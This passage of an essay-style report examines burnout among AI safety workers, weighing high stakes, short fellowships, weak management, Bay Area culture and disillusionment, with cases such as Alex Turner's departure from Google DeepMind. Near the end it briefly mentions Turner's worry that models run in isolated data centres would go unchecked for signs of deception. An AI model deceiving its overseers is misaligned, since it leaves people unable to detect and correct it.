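A Google DeepMind employee told the newspaper that making AI safer felt like an "impossible task", which is close to what Woods means by hopelessness. The employee said that many people were confused and were quitting or taking leave for their mental health. Some felt they were losing control, and some felt they were building something harmful. The employee also mentioned April protests at Google over the US Defense Department's use of AI models in classified military work, so the harm these people fear isn't necessarily extinction. The employee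 also may not work on safety.

The sick leave is good evidence that some people at AISI were suffering, but they faced both high stakes and a heavy workload, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Testers with too little time before a launch would be under strain in any industry, though a deadline is presumably harder to bear when a missed flaw could kill people. In Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian account of the same report, a former AISI employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful, sometimes toxic culture and management style. If that is true, the stakes wear people down partly by changing how their managers treat them.

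Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told the BBC that people still at Anthropic were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). He thought there was "a strong chance" that failing to slow AI development soon would end humanity in the near term. But frightened people aren't necessarily burned out, and Coxon's colleagues might describe themselves differently.

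The Financial Times also cited Hieu Pham, whose case is weaker evidence than it looks. In February 2026, while he was at OpenAI, Pham wrote that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing", and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) included the line. But he went on to ask, in a part of the post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘I am burnt out’*, what would be left for humans to do once AI became "overly good" and disrupted everything. He seems to have been at least as worried about people losing their purpose as about them losing their lives.

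Pham then left OpenAI. In a public statement he wrote that he was burnt out, and that the mental health problems he used to scoff at were "real, miserable, scary, and dangerous". He planned to take his family to Vietnam, his home country, and look for a cure for his conditions.

Pham was not a safety researcher. NDTV reports that he had spent just over seven months at OpenAI as a member of technical staff, and The Daily Star's *OpenAI engineer quits, citing burnout* adds that he had earlier helped develop the Grok-3 model at xAI. He said the work made him proud, but also wrote that "the intensive work came with a price". The SBS version of the Financial Times report gives this as a remark that building extremely intelligent things comes with a price, which sounds much more like a statement about the stakes. Pham's own wording better supports the explanation that he had simply worked too hard.

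### Stress and motivation from the same belief

Even if the stakes do exhaust people, it would be hard to relieve the strain without also weakening their motivation. Many people move into AI safety because they think the problem is enormous, too few people are working on it, and they might be able to help. Those beliefs get them through a difficult career change and also keep them awake at night. Persuading them that the stakes are lower might help them sleep, but it would give them less reason to do the work. It would also be dishonest if the stakes are as high as they think.

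The same belief can also make people feel better. Rodriguez says that working on these problems can be a source of "incredible meaning". Some respondents to Greenberg's survey reported that their anxiety fell once they started work, because doing even something small was easier to bear than dread. A couple of them objected that the survey let them rate how hard the work had been on their mental health but not say that it had helped.

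Some people felt better after taking a job that involves thinking about the stakes all day. This is a difficulty for the simplest version of the view, because if the stakes alone wore people down, the job should have made them feel worse. It suggests that helplessness causes much of the harm. Woods could agree, since people who have just started are likely to have more hope than people who have been trying for years.

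Believing that the stakes are high can cause both stress and motivation, but it can also cause one without the other, so none of this shows that people need the stress to stay motivated. Greenberg gives the example of a warrior whose civilisation may be wiped out, and who is more likely to lose if he goes into battle terrified. Rodriguez admitted to feeling a little drawn to the ideas that constant fear is the correct response to a danger this large and that fear and guilt would make her work harder. But when Greenberg asked how much fear she would choose to feel, she said it was clear to her that she would turn it far down, though not to zero. Irpan, who moved from robotics with an estimate of about 2% and a strong interest in the technical problem, has motivation that doesn't depend much on fear. But he never seems to have been very frightened, so his case doesn't show what would happen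 to Rodriguez's motivation if she became less afraid.

Belief in a coming catastrophe doesn't disable everyone who has it. Greenberg's grandfather thought the Nazis might take over the world, and went to fight them. Many people in the early 1960s had good reason to expect a nuclear war, and some coped far better than others. If the stakes are a main cause of burnout in AI safety, then among people with the same job, hours and contract, those who think extinction is likely and close should be the most worn out. Neither Greenberg's description of his survey results nor the Financial Times report includes that comparison. It would be worth making, particularly because people may find it flattering to blame their exhaustion on the stakes.

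## The view that insecure work and weak management are to blame

In 2026 Julian Hazell, head of AI strategy at the Astralis Foundation, published a post about how common anxiety and exhaustion seemed to be among people in AI safety. One reader, who doesn't work in the field, replied that blaming the stakes is partly right but also flattering. If people are worn out because humanity's survival depends on them, their exhaustion shows how much they matter, which gives a close-knit group a motive to believe it. The reader suggested the duller explanation that people in AI safety may simply live as young academics do, with long hours, perfectionism, rivalry over status, uncertain careers and colleagues who will sacrifice the rest of their lives to succeed.

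A flattering explanation can still be true, so this is only a reason to examine it more closely. The reader also had a practical worry. Distress that comes from confronting extinction would need new remedies, but if the cause is ordinary working conditions, AI safety organisations could start with whatever has worked in universities, which have faced the same trouble for decades.

Another commenter objected that universities haven't solved their own crisis, which the first reader conceded. The commenter mainly argued that early academic careers harm people through low pay, too many PhDs and no job security. AI safety is comparatively well funded and lacks those pressures, the commenter said, yet people in it report similar or worse distress, so something else must be hurting them, with fear of catastrophe the obvious candidate. This argument relies on AI safety offering newcomers secure jobs,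 which it often doesn't.

### From one temporary post to the next

Ruth, the invented researcher, did a fellowship and then lived on a grant for eight months before she found a job. Real newcomers follow much the same route. MATS (2026) advertised a ten-week fellowship for that autumn, and Pivotal (2026), a research programme in London, advertised a nine-week one for the summer. OpenAI (2026) announced a longer fellowship in April, but it still lasts less than five months.

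Roughly three-quarters of MATS fellows now get an extension of six to twelve months, and Pivotal offers up to six months for strong projects. In 2024, MATS fellows who wanted to continue had to win an outside grant first, typically from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, or the Long-Term Future Fund, which also paid for Prometheus's year of study. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, has said that 63% of its past fellows applied for money to work independently as soon as the programme ended. When that money runs out, they need a job, another grant or another fellowship.

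If Ruth's fellowship lasted ten weeks, she had a little over ten months of paid work before her first proper job. She had to persuade three sets of strangers to choose her, at the fellowship, the grantmaker and the employer. She probably began the grant application within weeks of arriving. Postdocs are insecure too, but their funding generally lasts years rather than months.

Long chains of fellowships seem to be less common. In one dataset of 647 fellowship alumni, only 11.1% did another fellowship afterwards. Nobody knows how many people in the field have permanent jobs, though. 80,000 Hours has run something like a census since 2024, but doesn't appear to have published how many respondents are on salaries, grants or fellowships.

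The annual supply of newcomers is very large for a field that probably employs only a few thousand people, even allowing for weaknesses in the estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026. That estimate goes back to Topaz (2026), a post announcing a new programme for people who don't do research. The post counts over 20 research fellowships but doesn't show how many places each contributes, and it draws on its authors' two years of running training programmes. Other writers repeat the number without adding new evidence. The estimate counts places, so someone who does two fellowships in a year presumably appears twice.

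### Employers who can't supervise

Getting even a temporary post has become much harder. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024, but more recently it has accepted between 4% and 7%. Kidd has said that many of those MATS turns away are proficient researchers with no better option. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, puts the acceptance rate at many fellowships below 3%, though this figure comes from the author's unpublished research.

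Such rates exaggerate the shortage of places, because someone who applies to ten programmes and gets into one adds nine rejections to the figures, though that person still had to write ten applications. Reviewers with thousands of applications to read can't spend long on each, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so some rejections are partly due to luck. Applicants who don't know this could easily take a rejection as a judgment of their ability.

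The next step is finding a permanent job. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They said that the field has too few senior researchers and that each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so even organisations with money to hire hold back. These organisations look for people who can set their own research direction and contribute almost at once with very little supervision.

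Employers have no time to spare on a bad hire, so they put most trust in a recommendation from a respected colleague who has worked with the candidate. Fellowships help people earn such a recommendation, but a three-month project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close guidance. AI companies mostly use existing staff to fill the engineering jobs that put safety research into their products. Employers also expected to need fewer junior staff for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI does more of it.

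Newcomers need supervision to become independent, but the people who could supervise them are too busy, so employers hire people who are already independent. Each new fellowship gives more people a start but also adds applicants for the same jobs. Teichman collected impressions rather than statistics, and MATS has an interest in the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route into work. The finding that supervisors are scarce is more believable because it is less convenient for an organisation that trains juniors.

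### A career switch that failed

The software developer who retrained in AI policy wrote up the attempt in the style of a software failure report, to work out what went wrong and invite suggestions. They had studied philosophy at Oxford, graduated with first-class honours in 2014 and started working in software in 2017. In 2019 they became alarmed by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They taught themselves statistics and calculus while working and made friends at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. By early 2023 they were "extremely burnt out from coding" and fed up with feeling helpless about AI.

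They had noticed that AI researchers and policymakers often misunderstood each other without realising it, and thought someone who understood both could help. A proposal about AI helped them win scholarships to a Canadian master's programme in international affairs. After years of feeling merely adequate as a developer, they were one of the strongest students in their year in quantitative subjects, and the programme asked them to help teach statistics. They wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises. Nobody on the faculty knew enough about AI to assess it, so they had to find an outside expert. Every couple of weeks, they emailed summaries of AI safety research to a senior government official who had asked about it. They finished with a government internship and graduated that autumn.

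Then they applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, including some that were open only to insiders. They looked up every organisation affiliated with the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review of AI's risks, and applied wherever there was a vacancy. They didn't get any interviews. One organisation, SaferAI, suggested a related job, but they didn't get it either. A year after the internship ended, they had lost the motivation to keep up with new research and had reached "a personal breaking point" with putting their life on hold. They didn't think they had the energy to continue, even if that was the right choice.

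The developer mostly blames their own planning. They had seen a clear need and assumed there would be jobs to meet it. They now find this embarrassing, since they live in Canada and could have predicted public spending cuts. They also had little experience of policy work, and had no good answer to the question on SaferAI's application form about the most impactful area of AI governance they had worked on. Nobody would hire them as a translator until researchers or officials accepted that the two groups were misunderstanding each other. The developer had prepared examples for an interview but hadn't worked out how to get one.

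They still can't reconcile the result with how often researchers and officials told them they sounded extremely well qualified. The praise and the result may both have been justified. Employers told Teichman that candidates for governance work most often lacked direct experience of government, and one summer's internship may not have been enough. Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites unpublished data showing a strong need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, which the developer had spent years acquiring, though a need somewhere in the field doesn't guarantee a vacancy in Canada.

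This case fits the view that insecure work is to blame, because a year of unanswered applications would exhaust someone in any profession. But the developer first burned out in an ordinary software job, before the switch, and never held an AI safety job, so their experience isn't evidence about what such jobs do to people. They also don't expect to regret trying, because it reminded them what it was like to feel good at something.

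They advise readers not to rely on one story and to look for a survey of people who have attempted the same move. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is close to such a survey. It draws on interviews with 18 professionals, averaging 15 years of experience, who had made serious efforts to enter the field, and with seven organisation leaders and recruiters. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including a work trial and two tests that took eight hours in total. Many candidates got little or no feedback, so they couldn't tell a real gap in their skills from bad timing. Seven candidates had at some point felt they couldn't keep up the effort.

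Most of these professionals came forward after an earlier article on hiring by the same writers, so people with complaints are probably overrepresented. Employers are also struggling. One received 670 applications for one post, and a recruiter spoke to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs. A comment on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* calls the result a failure of the job market. With 300 to 500 applicants for each position, employers can take the best one and turn away others who are nearly as good. Some of those turned away eventually leave for other fields because they need a job.

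Being told that the field desperately needs people makes this harder to accept. In May 2026 the training organisation BlueDot Impact held an online panel called "AI Safety Needs Generalists — Here's How to Get In". According to *On revolutionary love in AI safety* (2026), some attendees became frustrated in the chat, especially those who had just been turned down for the Generator Residency, the programme Topaz had announced.

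### Management, and people with something to compare it to

The Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley for people who organise, recruit and manage, took 27 residents in the summer of 2026. One of them wrote that several had been surprised by basic problems in working with more senior people. Expectations weren't always clear, communication could be poor, and senior people sometimes forgot tasks that weren't urgent. Some were remarkably effective in an emergency but much less reliable at following through on ordinary work.

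The resident suspects that a field built around very high stakes rewards people for responding to emergencies and gives them less credit for the boring habits that make someone good to work with. Clear instructions and useful feedback can seem unimportant next to urgent work. If so, the stakes and weak management aren't entirely separate explanations, because believing the world is in danger can make someone a worse manager. A junior employee may then spend an unpleasant, unproductive week confused about what the manager wants.

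Lack of training is a simpler cause. Joe Hajj, who spent the residency working on this problem, interviewed more than ten AI safety managers. He reports in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* that new managers typically get no training and learn through trial and error, occasional mentoring, or whatever resources they can find themselves. He is piloting workshops to fix this, so he has some reason to stress the gap, but one would expect it in a young field that promotes researchers quickly. Employers could also begin to address it within months, unlike the fear of extinction.

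People who arrive mid-career notice bad management more. Someone who entered AI safety straight from university may think vague instructions are normal, while someone from a good newsroom, law firm or security team knows they aren't. Experienced candidates notice bad management even before they are hired. One person interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* spent weeks on applications and tests, then found the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted.

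People who switch mid-career also have more to lose. A 40-year-old lawyer may have a spouse, children, old friends, a professional reputation and a city they like, and a ten-week fellowship elsewhere disrupts all of that and may lead nowhere. Emily Marais, in the discussion of *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), wished for openings that don't require moving away for months at a time. The Generator resident points out that people in this position need more than a belief in the danger. They need a job that uses their ten years of experience, and organisations competent enough that leaving a successful career doesn't feel like joining something "held together by vibes".

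The resident presents this as tentative, noting that Berkeley is unusually intense and that other high-pressure fields may have the same problems. The resident also describes a colleague who burned out quickly and went back to a more conventional path. The resident doesn't think workload alone explains the burnout, because the colleague also found it hard to get away from AI safety outside working hours.

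### Good pay and short contracts

The commenter who called AI safety well funded had a point. MATS pays its fellows $5,000 a month and covers housing, meals and travel, which many doctoral students would envy. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs the Generator Residency with the research centre Constellation, has raised $50 million for talent infrastructure, according to an announcement listed in the EA Forum index *Building the field of AI safety*. Permanent jobs exist too. Kairos says it doubled in size in six months and is hiring for ten roles, and MATS's job advertisement *Recruiting Lead* gives a target of more than 40 full-time hires within a year.

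But $5,000 a month for a ten-week fellowship comes to about $11,000, and a fellow who gets no extension has to live on that while looking for the next post. A postdoc with a lower salary and a two-year contract can sign a lease. Good pay makes a gap between posts easier to get through if the person can save, but they still don't know whether they will find more work. Funders can make the insecurity worse if they pay for training places faster than organisations create jobs. Kairos and MATS exist largely to bring more people into the field, so although their own hiring is welcome, it may increase competition for research jobs elsewhere.

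Newcomers to AI safety and academia face many of the same pressures, so the similar distress in the two fields is poor evidence that the stakes are responsible. It doesn't show that the pressures are responsible either. Bianchi and Schonfeld doubt that job stress is the main cause of burnout, and their doubts apply here too. Nobody has tested whether AI safety workers recover once they get a permanent post.

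Insecure work also can't explain every case. The AISI staff who took sick leave already had jobs, and so did the Google DeepMind employee who called making AI safer an impossible task. Impossible testing schedules are a management problem, and they may account for much of the trouble at AISI. But a longer contract would not resolve the DeepMind employee's complaint, which was about the work itself.

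## The view that the field's culture is to blame

Suppose Ruth had two offers for the same testing job, with the same pay, contract and manager. In Berkeley she would share a house with four other safety researchers, and in Toronto she would live with her sister, a nurse. People who blame the field's culture would expect her to get much more worn out in Berkeley, where everyone around her would talk about AI all evening and admire her for working through the weekend. If the stakes or the contract were the main cause, her choice should make little difference. Most of the evidence for the cultural view comes from the San Francisco Bay Area, so it may not apply to a government tester in London or a lone researcher at a university.

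### Work, home and friends

The Generator resident who wrote about weak management spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, where people from many AI safety organisations have desks. The resident writes that someone in the Bay Area can easily work and live with AI safety people, go to an AI safety event in the evening and spend the weekend with friends from the field.

The resident's colleague who burned out had arrived well connected in AI safety and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in it. After burning out, the colleague gave up some AI safety work they had been doing before the summer. The resident thinks the surroundings contributed. People discussed AI over lunch, the housemates worked on AI, and conversation at social events turned to rationalism. This is a secondhand account of one person, but long hours or a short contract would not easily explain it.

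A senior programme manager suggested to the resident that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop. That may also be true, but moving to another city would get the colleague away from the housemates without changing the stakes. Greenberg, who lives in New York, told 80,000 Hours that on some visits to the Bay Area he couldn't have a single conversation that wasn't about AI, even at parties, and that this can feel oppressive.

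The overlap between work and personal life also makes disagreements more painful. In December 2025 Transformer reported that it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. The therapists Rodriguez interviewed said that some patients could no longer relate to close friends who disagreed with them about timelines, or about whether it is acceptable to do safety work at a company like OpenAI. A safety researcher may live with someone whose work they think is helping to end the world, which makes the disagreement harder to leave at the office than it would be in most jobs.

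On this view, the culture also makes quitting harder. *You're not burning out because you're tired*, a post about effective altruists, argues that people who feel bad about a job normally try to fix the problem and leave if that fails, so serious burnout usually requires something that stops them from leaving. The post looks for that obstacle in the culture of effective altruism. One plausible example is that a researcher who met their partner, friends and housemates through the field could lose much more than a salary by leaving.

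### Relying on one group for everything

Brennan's essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk magazine, August 2025) describes what can happen when this dependence becomes extreme. Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, interviewed ten people associated with its most troubled groups.

One of those groups was Leverage Research, an independent organisation that put much of its effort into a general theory of psychology. Its researchers lived together, which saved money, and mostly dated and socialised with each other. Leverage provided meals and transport and handled their mail. Some of its research groups held very long sessions examining one another's minds, and when these sessions brought on mental health crises, Leverage took care of the people affected. Each arrangement could seem practical or kind, but many researchers came to depend on Leverage for work, therapy,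 friendship, romance and housing. Their ties to everyone else faded, and some found themselves helpless after they left.

If an employee's manager treats her badly, she can complain to her sister, who has no stake in the matter and may tell her to quit. But if the person she confides in is also her colleague and landlord, complaining could put her job and home at risk, and everyone she might ask for a second opinion already knows the manager. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of troubled groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organisation, and that a major difference is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave.

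Leverage is very weak evidence of how common such trouble is in AI safety. Brennan calls the rationalist community as a whole "remarkably functional", and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting when they are. Sharing a house with colleagues in Berkeley doesn't make a researcher's life like life at Leverage, but a researcher who loses a job and a home in the same week is in trouble even if everyone has behaved well.

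Brennan also describes a less dramatic harm. People who believe that AI may soon kill everyone can find it hard to care about being a nurse or a novelist, but many of them don't have the skills for safety research or policy. Some are rejected repeatedly, or drift between small grants and badly run nonprofits. Brennan asks rationalists not to act as if the lives of people who can't work in AI safety are pointless.

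### Admiration for the hardest worker

People inside the field compete for respect too. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that in a community that values doing good, people can come to feel that being the hardest worker earns them social credit. They may then push themselves well past the point that anyone admires. He doesn't think anybody wants the community to be like this, but believing that others judge them by how hard they work is enough to make people compete.

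Rodriguez noticed some of this in herself. She had told herself that she wanted to work harder purely to have more impact, but realized that she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to see her as a good student. If she cared only about impact, she should go home once she had proof that she achieves nothing after nine in the evening. But her wish for admiration would still give her a reason to stay, because colleagues can see that she stayed late much more easily than they can see what she achieved. This problem is probably worse in AI safety than in most fields, because results are hard to see.

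Rodriguez thinks her employer, 80,000 Hours, may contribute to the guilt. It encourages people to be ambitious because the problems are so hard, and she feels this creates an expectation they fail to meet. Seeing her own part as modest would probably ease the guilt, but she worries that spreading that idea would work against the organisation's mission.

Greenberg also blames the habit of justifying everything by its impact. Effective altruists often talk like utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. A person who tries to live strictly by that rule needs an altruistic reason to see their friends, such as returning to work refreshed. Greenberg says the real reason is that they like their friends. He thinks people who neglect the other things they value feel increasingly drawn to those things, and that this is one cause of burnout. Greenberg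 advocates a rival philosophy. A utilitarian could reply that if following the rule strictly burns people out, the rule implies that they should relax.

In *You're enough*, a productivity coach who works with effective altruists suggests treating effort the way the movement treats donations. The coach admires people who give away half their income but doesn't expect it, and still deeply respects those who give 10%. The coach works less than 40 hours a week on average because of chronic illness, and found that hard to accept.

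All this comes from a few people's impressions. Nobody seems to have checked whether the people in AI safety who work the longest hours get more respect or better jobs. If they don't, organisations might relieve some of the pressure just by saying so.

### Ordinary life during an emergency

Anna Salamon, whose question about molecules led Turner to change direction, later became concerned about people who had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an "emergency". In the LessWrong post *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) explained when doing so makes sense.

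She begins by arguing that people can get more done today by skipping sleep, meals and exercise, or by running up debts and using up their friends' goodwill, but that this leaves them able to do less later. Skipping a night's sleep may be worth it if the deadline is five hours away, but people who want to get as much done as possible over a year will probably do better by sleeping tonight.

It also matters whether people know what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows they need money, and might sensibly work very long hours at a mind-numbing job to get it. But someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem can't tell which of their abilities will help, so they shouldn't give up reading widely, making friends and learning new skills to spend more hours on one plan that may be wrong.

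Salamon wouldn't have been surprised if AI's most dangerous period was only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. She was more confident that nobody had an accurate plan for making AI safe. Mostly for that reason, she thought that most people who were burning themselves out might contribute at least as much, even over five years, if they built up their general abilities instead. She had seen effective altruists exhaust themselves on machine learning internships chosen more or less at random.

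Salamon's argument still applies to somebody in late 2026 who expects superintelligence within two years, because two years is far too long to go without proper sleep. Very short timelines do weaken the case for slow investments such as a second degree, and they give a person with a good plan more reason to sprint. Salamon allowed for this, though she had doubts about sprinting even then.

She didn't think that taking AI risk seriously had to damage people. She thought some treat it as a wake-up call, as some people do after nearly dying. They drop obligations that never mattered, see more of their friends and attempt bolder research. She suggested distinguishing this response from burnout by looking at how the person lives. Someone who has woken up exercises and keeps a home that suits them, while someone who is burning out may live on stimulants in a house no one would want, with no time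 to read a textbook.

In the comments, Salamon describes people who had set aside days for their friends but could no longer enjoy sitting on a beach with a few beers. She herself badly wanted to try for a child around 2016, but decided to wait because she expected short timelines and thought she might contribute to AI safety. Most of the people she trusted and consulted thought the decision was sound, both then and a few years later. She ended up in "a sort of bleached out depression" and found it difficult to care about anything, which she attributes partly to that decision. She can't know how she would have felt otherwise, but her account suggests that friends who share one's assumptions may not notice when a sacrifice is going badly.

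Those friends can also press people to make the sacrifice. In *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a job-seeker asked whether any safety jobs didn't require moving to London or the Bay Area. One person replied that some people have good reasons to stay put, such as a family that needs them, but reproached the job-seeker for letting a preference about where to live keep them from helping with "the single most consequential events in the history of human civilization", a comparison that makes almost any personal preference look petty.

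People can also use the emergency to excuse treating others badly. A commenter on Salamon's post thought that the burned-out people they knew had suffered from poor working conditions, or had relied on support and community that were promised but never came. Someone replied that they had heard people use the urgency of AI risk to justify not fixing such conditions, because doing so would take up managers' time. Where that happens, the field's culture is partly to blame for weak management.

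Rob Bensinger, another commenter, liked the post but thought it pushed readers too far in one direction. He argued that a parent who saves for a child's education also has a reason to make sure AI doesn't kill the child first, so working on AI and building a family don't really conflict. He thought many people need to hear that they ask too little of themselves, and that some might flourish by doing harder things. Salamon answered that she hadn't wanted to write a rallying cry against burnout. Her story about postponing having a child brought him closer to her view on that subject.

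*A simple argument for trying less hard*, a post from June 2026, adds a reason that applies even to people who feel fine. Nobody in the field can be sure that their work does more good than harm, so they need to keep checking. The post argues that people who push themselves to their limits have less time to reflect and are more tempted to rationalise their work. If so, an exhausted researcher might be among the last to notice that a project is doing harm.

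### Outsiders who stay away

Some experienced people keep their distance because of this culture. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

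The field's working habits add to this distrust. Krueger says some academics think LessWrong users are confident about things they don't understand, partly because of unsupported claims that have circulated there. When he asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Researchers who study how computers process language complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods. Hiring can also be closed to outsiders. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a team, said it was much easier to take somebody he knew than to vet "literally a random person from the internet".

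Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also pays for much of AI safety, so this criticism does not come from an opponent of the field. Many insiders agree with it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026) notes that the specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* named insularity among the movement's main mistakes.

The Generator resident thinks people who arrive mid-career may find the community "a tad cult-ish", with its overlapping friendships and shorthand. One colleague was bothered to discover that he had picked up so many gestures and speech habits from people in the field that somebody could tell who had influenced him. People everywhere imitate their friends, but a lawyer new to the field might still find this strange.

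This is good evidence that insularity keeps talented people out of the field, but weaker evidence that it causes burnout, since it concerns academics who never joined. Insularity may contribute to burnout indirectly by leaving fewer experienced people to supervise junior researchers. Academics who do join may also lose the respect of former colleagues before earning that of new ones. The distrust seems to be fading, though, and Saphra says safety research is now a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students.

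### Loneliness without the community

Close communities also protect people. The resident is mostly glad to have spent the summer at Constellation, because being around others who understand the work makes an unusual career less lonely and collaboration easier. By contrast, Rodriguez's therapists said some of their patients feel cut off because friends and relatives think they are alarmist or have joined a cult.

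Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, a shared house meant to recruit talented young rationalists. He told Brennan that on tired mornings he reminded himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. His mood improved, and he now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. Blume's case supports Bensinger's point that high expectations can help people flourish, but Blume thinks nobody can live that way forever without burning out.

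People far from the main hubs often feel isolated. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel lonely or disconnected* describes a 2024 survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, of whom 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Of the 36 who answered the loneliness question, 24 said they had sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career, and two said always. The survey's organiser also conducted 35 long interviews, found a tinge of sadness in many of them, and began exploring shared offices in Sydney and Melbourne.

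The survey doesn't establish that isolation is worse outside the hubs, because nobody asked people in Berkeley the same question. In Greenberg's survey, 32% reported loneliness or isolation, but he asked a broader group a different question. The Australians and New Zealanders also rated the shortage of local jobs and mentors a bigger obstacle than the lack of a local network. Still, some people are sure distance makes things worse. One commenter who had returned to an ordinary job in Philadelphia called it "crazymaking" to think about AI safety in a place with so little support or understanding.

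Ruth might therefore be lonelier in Toronto than in Berkeley, even with her sister there. Many people may do best with a few colleagues who share the worry and plenty of friends who don't, which is close to what Irpan means by enjoying the community in moderation. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes spreading the field over more cities, both to let newcomers meet people near home and because too much concentration leads to groupthink. Smaller hubs might also make it harder to spend every evening with colleagues.

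### People who were already prone to strain

The culture could also be blamed for traits that people bring with them. If AI safety attracts anxious perfectionists, many of its people will be exhausted even if nobody encourages overwork. Greenberg suspects that many high achievers learned when they were young to get results by being harsh with themselves, and are scared to stop because it has always worked. The coach's clients struggle with their own expectations at least as much as with anyone else's. One reader of Salamon's post admitted to being drawn to emergencies because they leave no hard choices to make.

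Age may also matter. Many people enter the field young, before they have learned how hard they can work or how to set limits. Some of them would probably have had a difficult few years in any demanding job.

A culture can harm someone who was already prone to strain. The colleague who burned out during the Generator Residency already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and being in the middle of the Bay Area scene made it harder. The same person might have coped well at an accounting firm where everyone goes home at six and nobody talks about work over dinner.

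To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow people from before they entered the field, or compare people with similar temperaments who do the same job inside and outside a hub. The Generator resident planned a more modest study for autumn 2026, interviewing AI safety workers and, where possible, relatives, partners and old friends who knew them beforehand. If a mother said that her son never rested at school either, that would suggest his overwork began before he entered the field. There would be more reason to blame the culture if a friend remembered him playing football every Saturday until he moved to Berkeley, though friends who resent the move may remember his earlier life too favourably.

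## The view that disillusionment is a judgement, not a symptom

Fear, short contracts and a demanding culture could each wear out someone whose work was going well, but some people leave because they have concluded that their work isn't going well. Suppose a structural engineer resigns after her firm ignores three of her reports about a bridge. She may be exhausted and benefit from a holiday, but somebody still ought to inspect the bridge. Similarly, if Ruth left because her eleven reports had never delayed a launch, somebody ought to look into why, even if she was also exhausted.

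Treating disillusioned employees as unwell can suit an employer, which can then offer counselling and leave their complaints unanswered. But even a rested, thoughtful person can misjudge a company, and most people who resign probably have more than one reason.

A disillusioned person's options also depend on what they have concluded. Someone who thinks their employer won't act on its stated values can do the same research elsewhere. Someone who thinks their research is irrelevant to the danger can change topic without changing employer. Someone who thinks that trying to help makes things worse may have to leave the field.

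### Employers that don't act on their values

Alex Turner, who once risked his doctorate to get into AI safety, left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026. His *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a campaign that began in January, after US Department of Homeland Security officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. The campaign soon shifted to stopping Google from giving the Pentagon its AI models for "all lawful use", which would allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google DeepMind and several of its leaders had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

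Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and got Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. He used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a body to review contracts. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Their junior colleagues seemed excited by the proposal, but the senior staff never gave him an assessment. He also asked outsiders for help. Stuart Russell agreed on stage to poll the members of his AI ethics association about a statement, but neither the poll nor the statement appeared. In late April, Turner learned from a Signal group that Google had signed the contract. Its ethical limits weren't binding.

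Managers had repeatedly told Turner that Google would never accept such a deal. He had circulated a memo predicting that it would, based on its past behaviour and the government's power over it. Because he made that prediction before the deal, his loss of faith is hard to dismiss as gloom caused by exhaustion.

His case has gaps, though. He can't know what Dean or Hassabis did in private, and he infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave. He acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. One reader of *Why I left Google DeepMind* on LessWrong thought his hopes had been overly optimistic, "bordering on outright naive", and someone who expected less of Google would have been less disillusioned.

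Turner objected mainly to weapons and surveillance, but he also connects the deal to AI takeover. He expects the Pentagon to run Google's models in isolated data centres, where by default nobody with the right training would check the models' reasoning for signs of deception. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that multiple employees publicly said they resigned over the deal. When Turner wrote, the only other person he knew of who had done so was a director of Android security, who didn't work on AI safety.

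Mrinank Sharma's reasons are less clear. He headed Anthropic's safeguards research team, according to CNN (2026), and his last day was 9 February 2026. In his resignation letter, published as *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in wider society and at Anthropic, where staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most.

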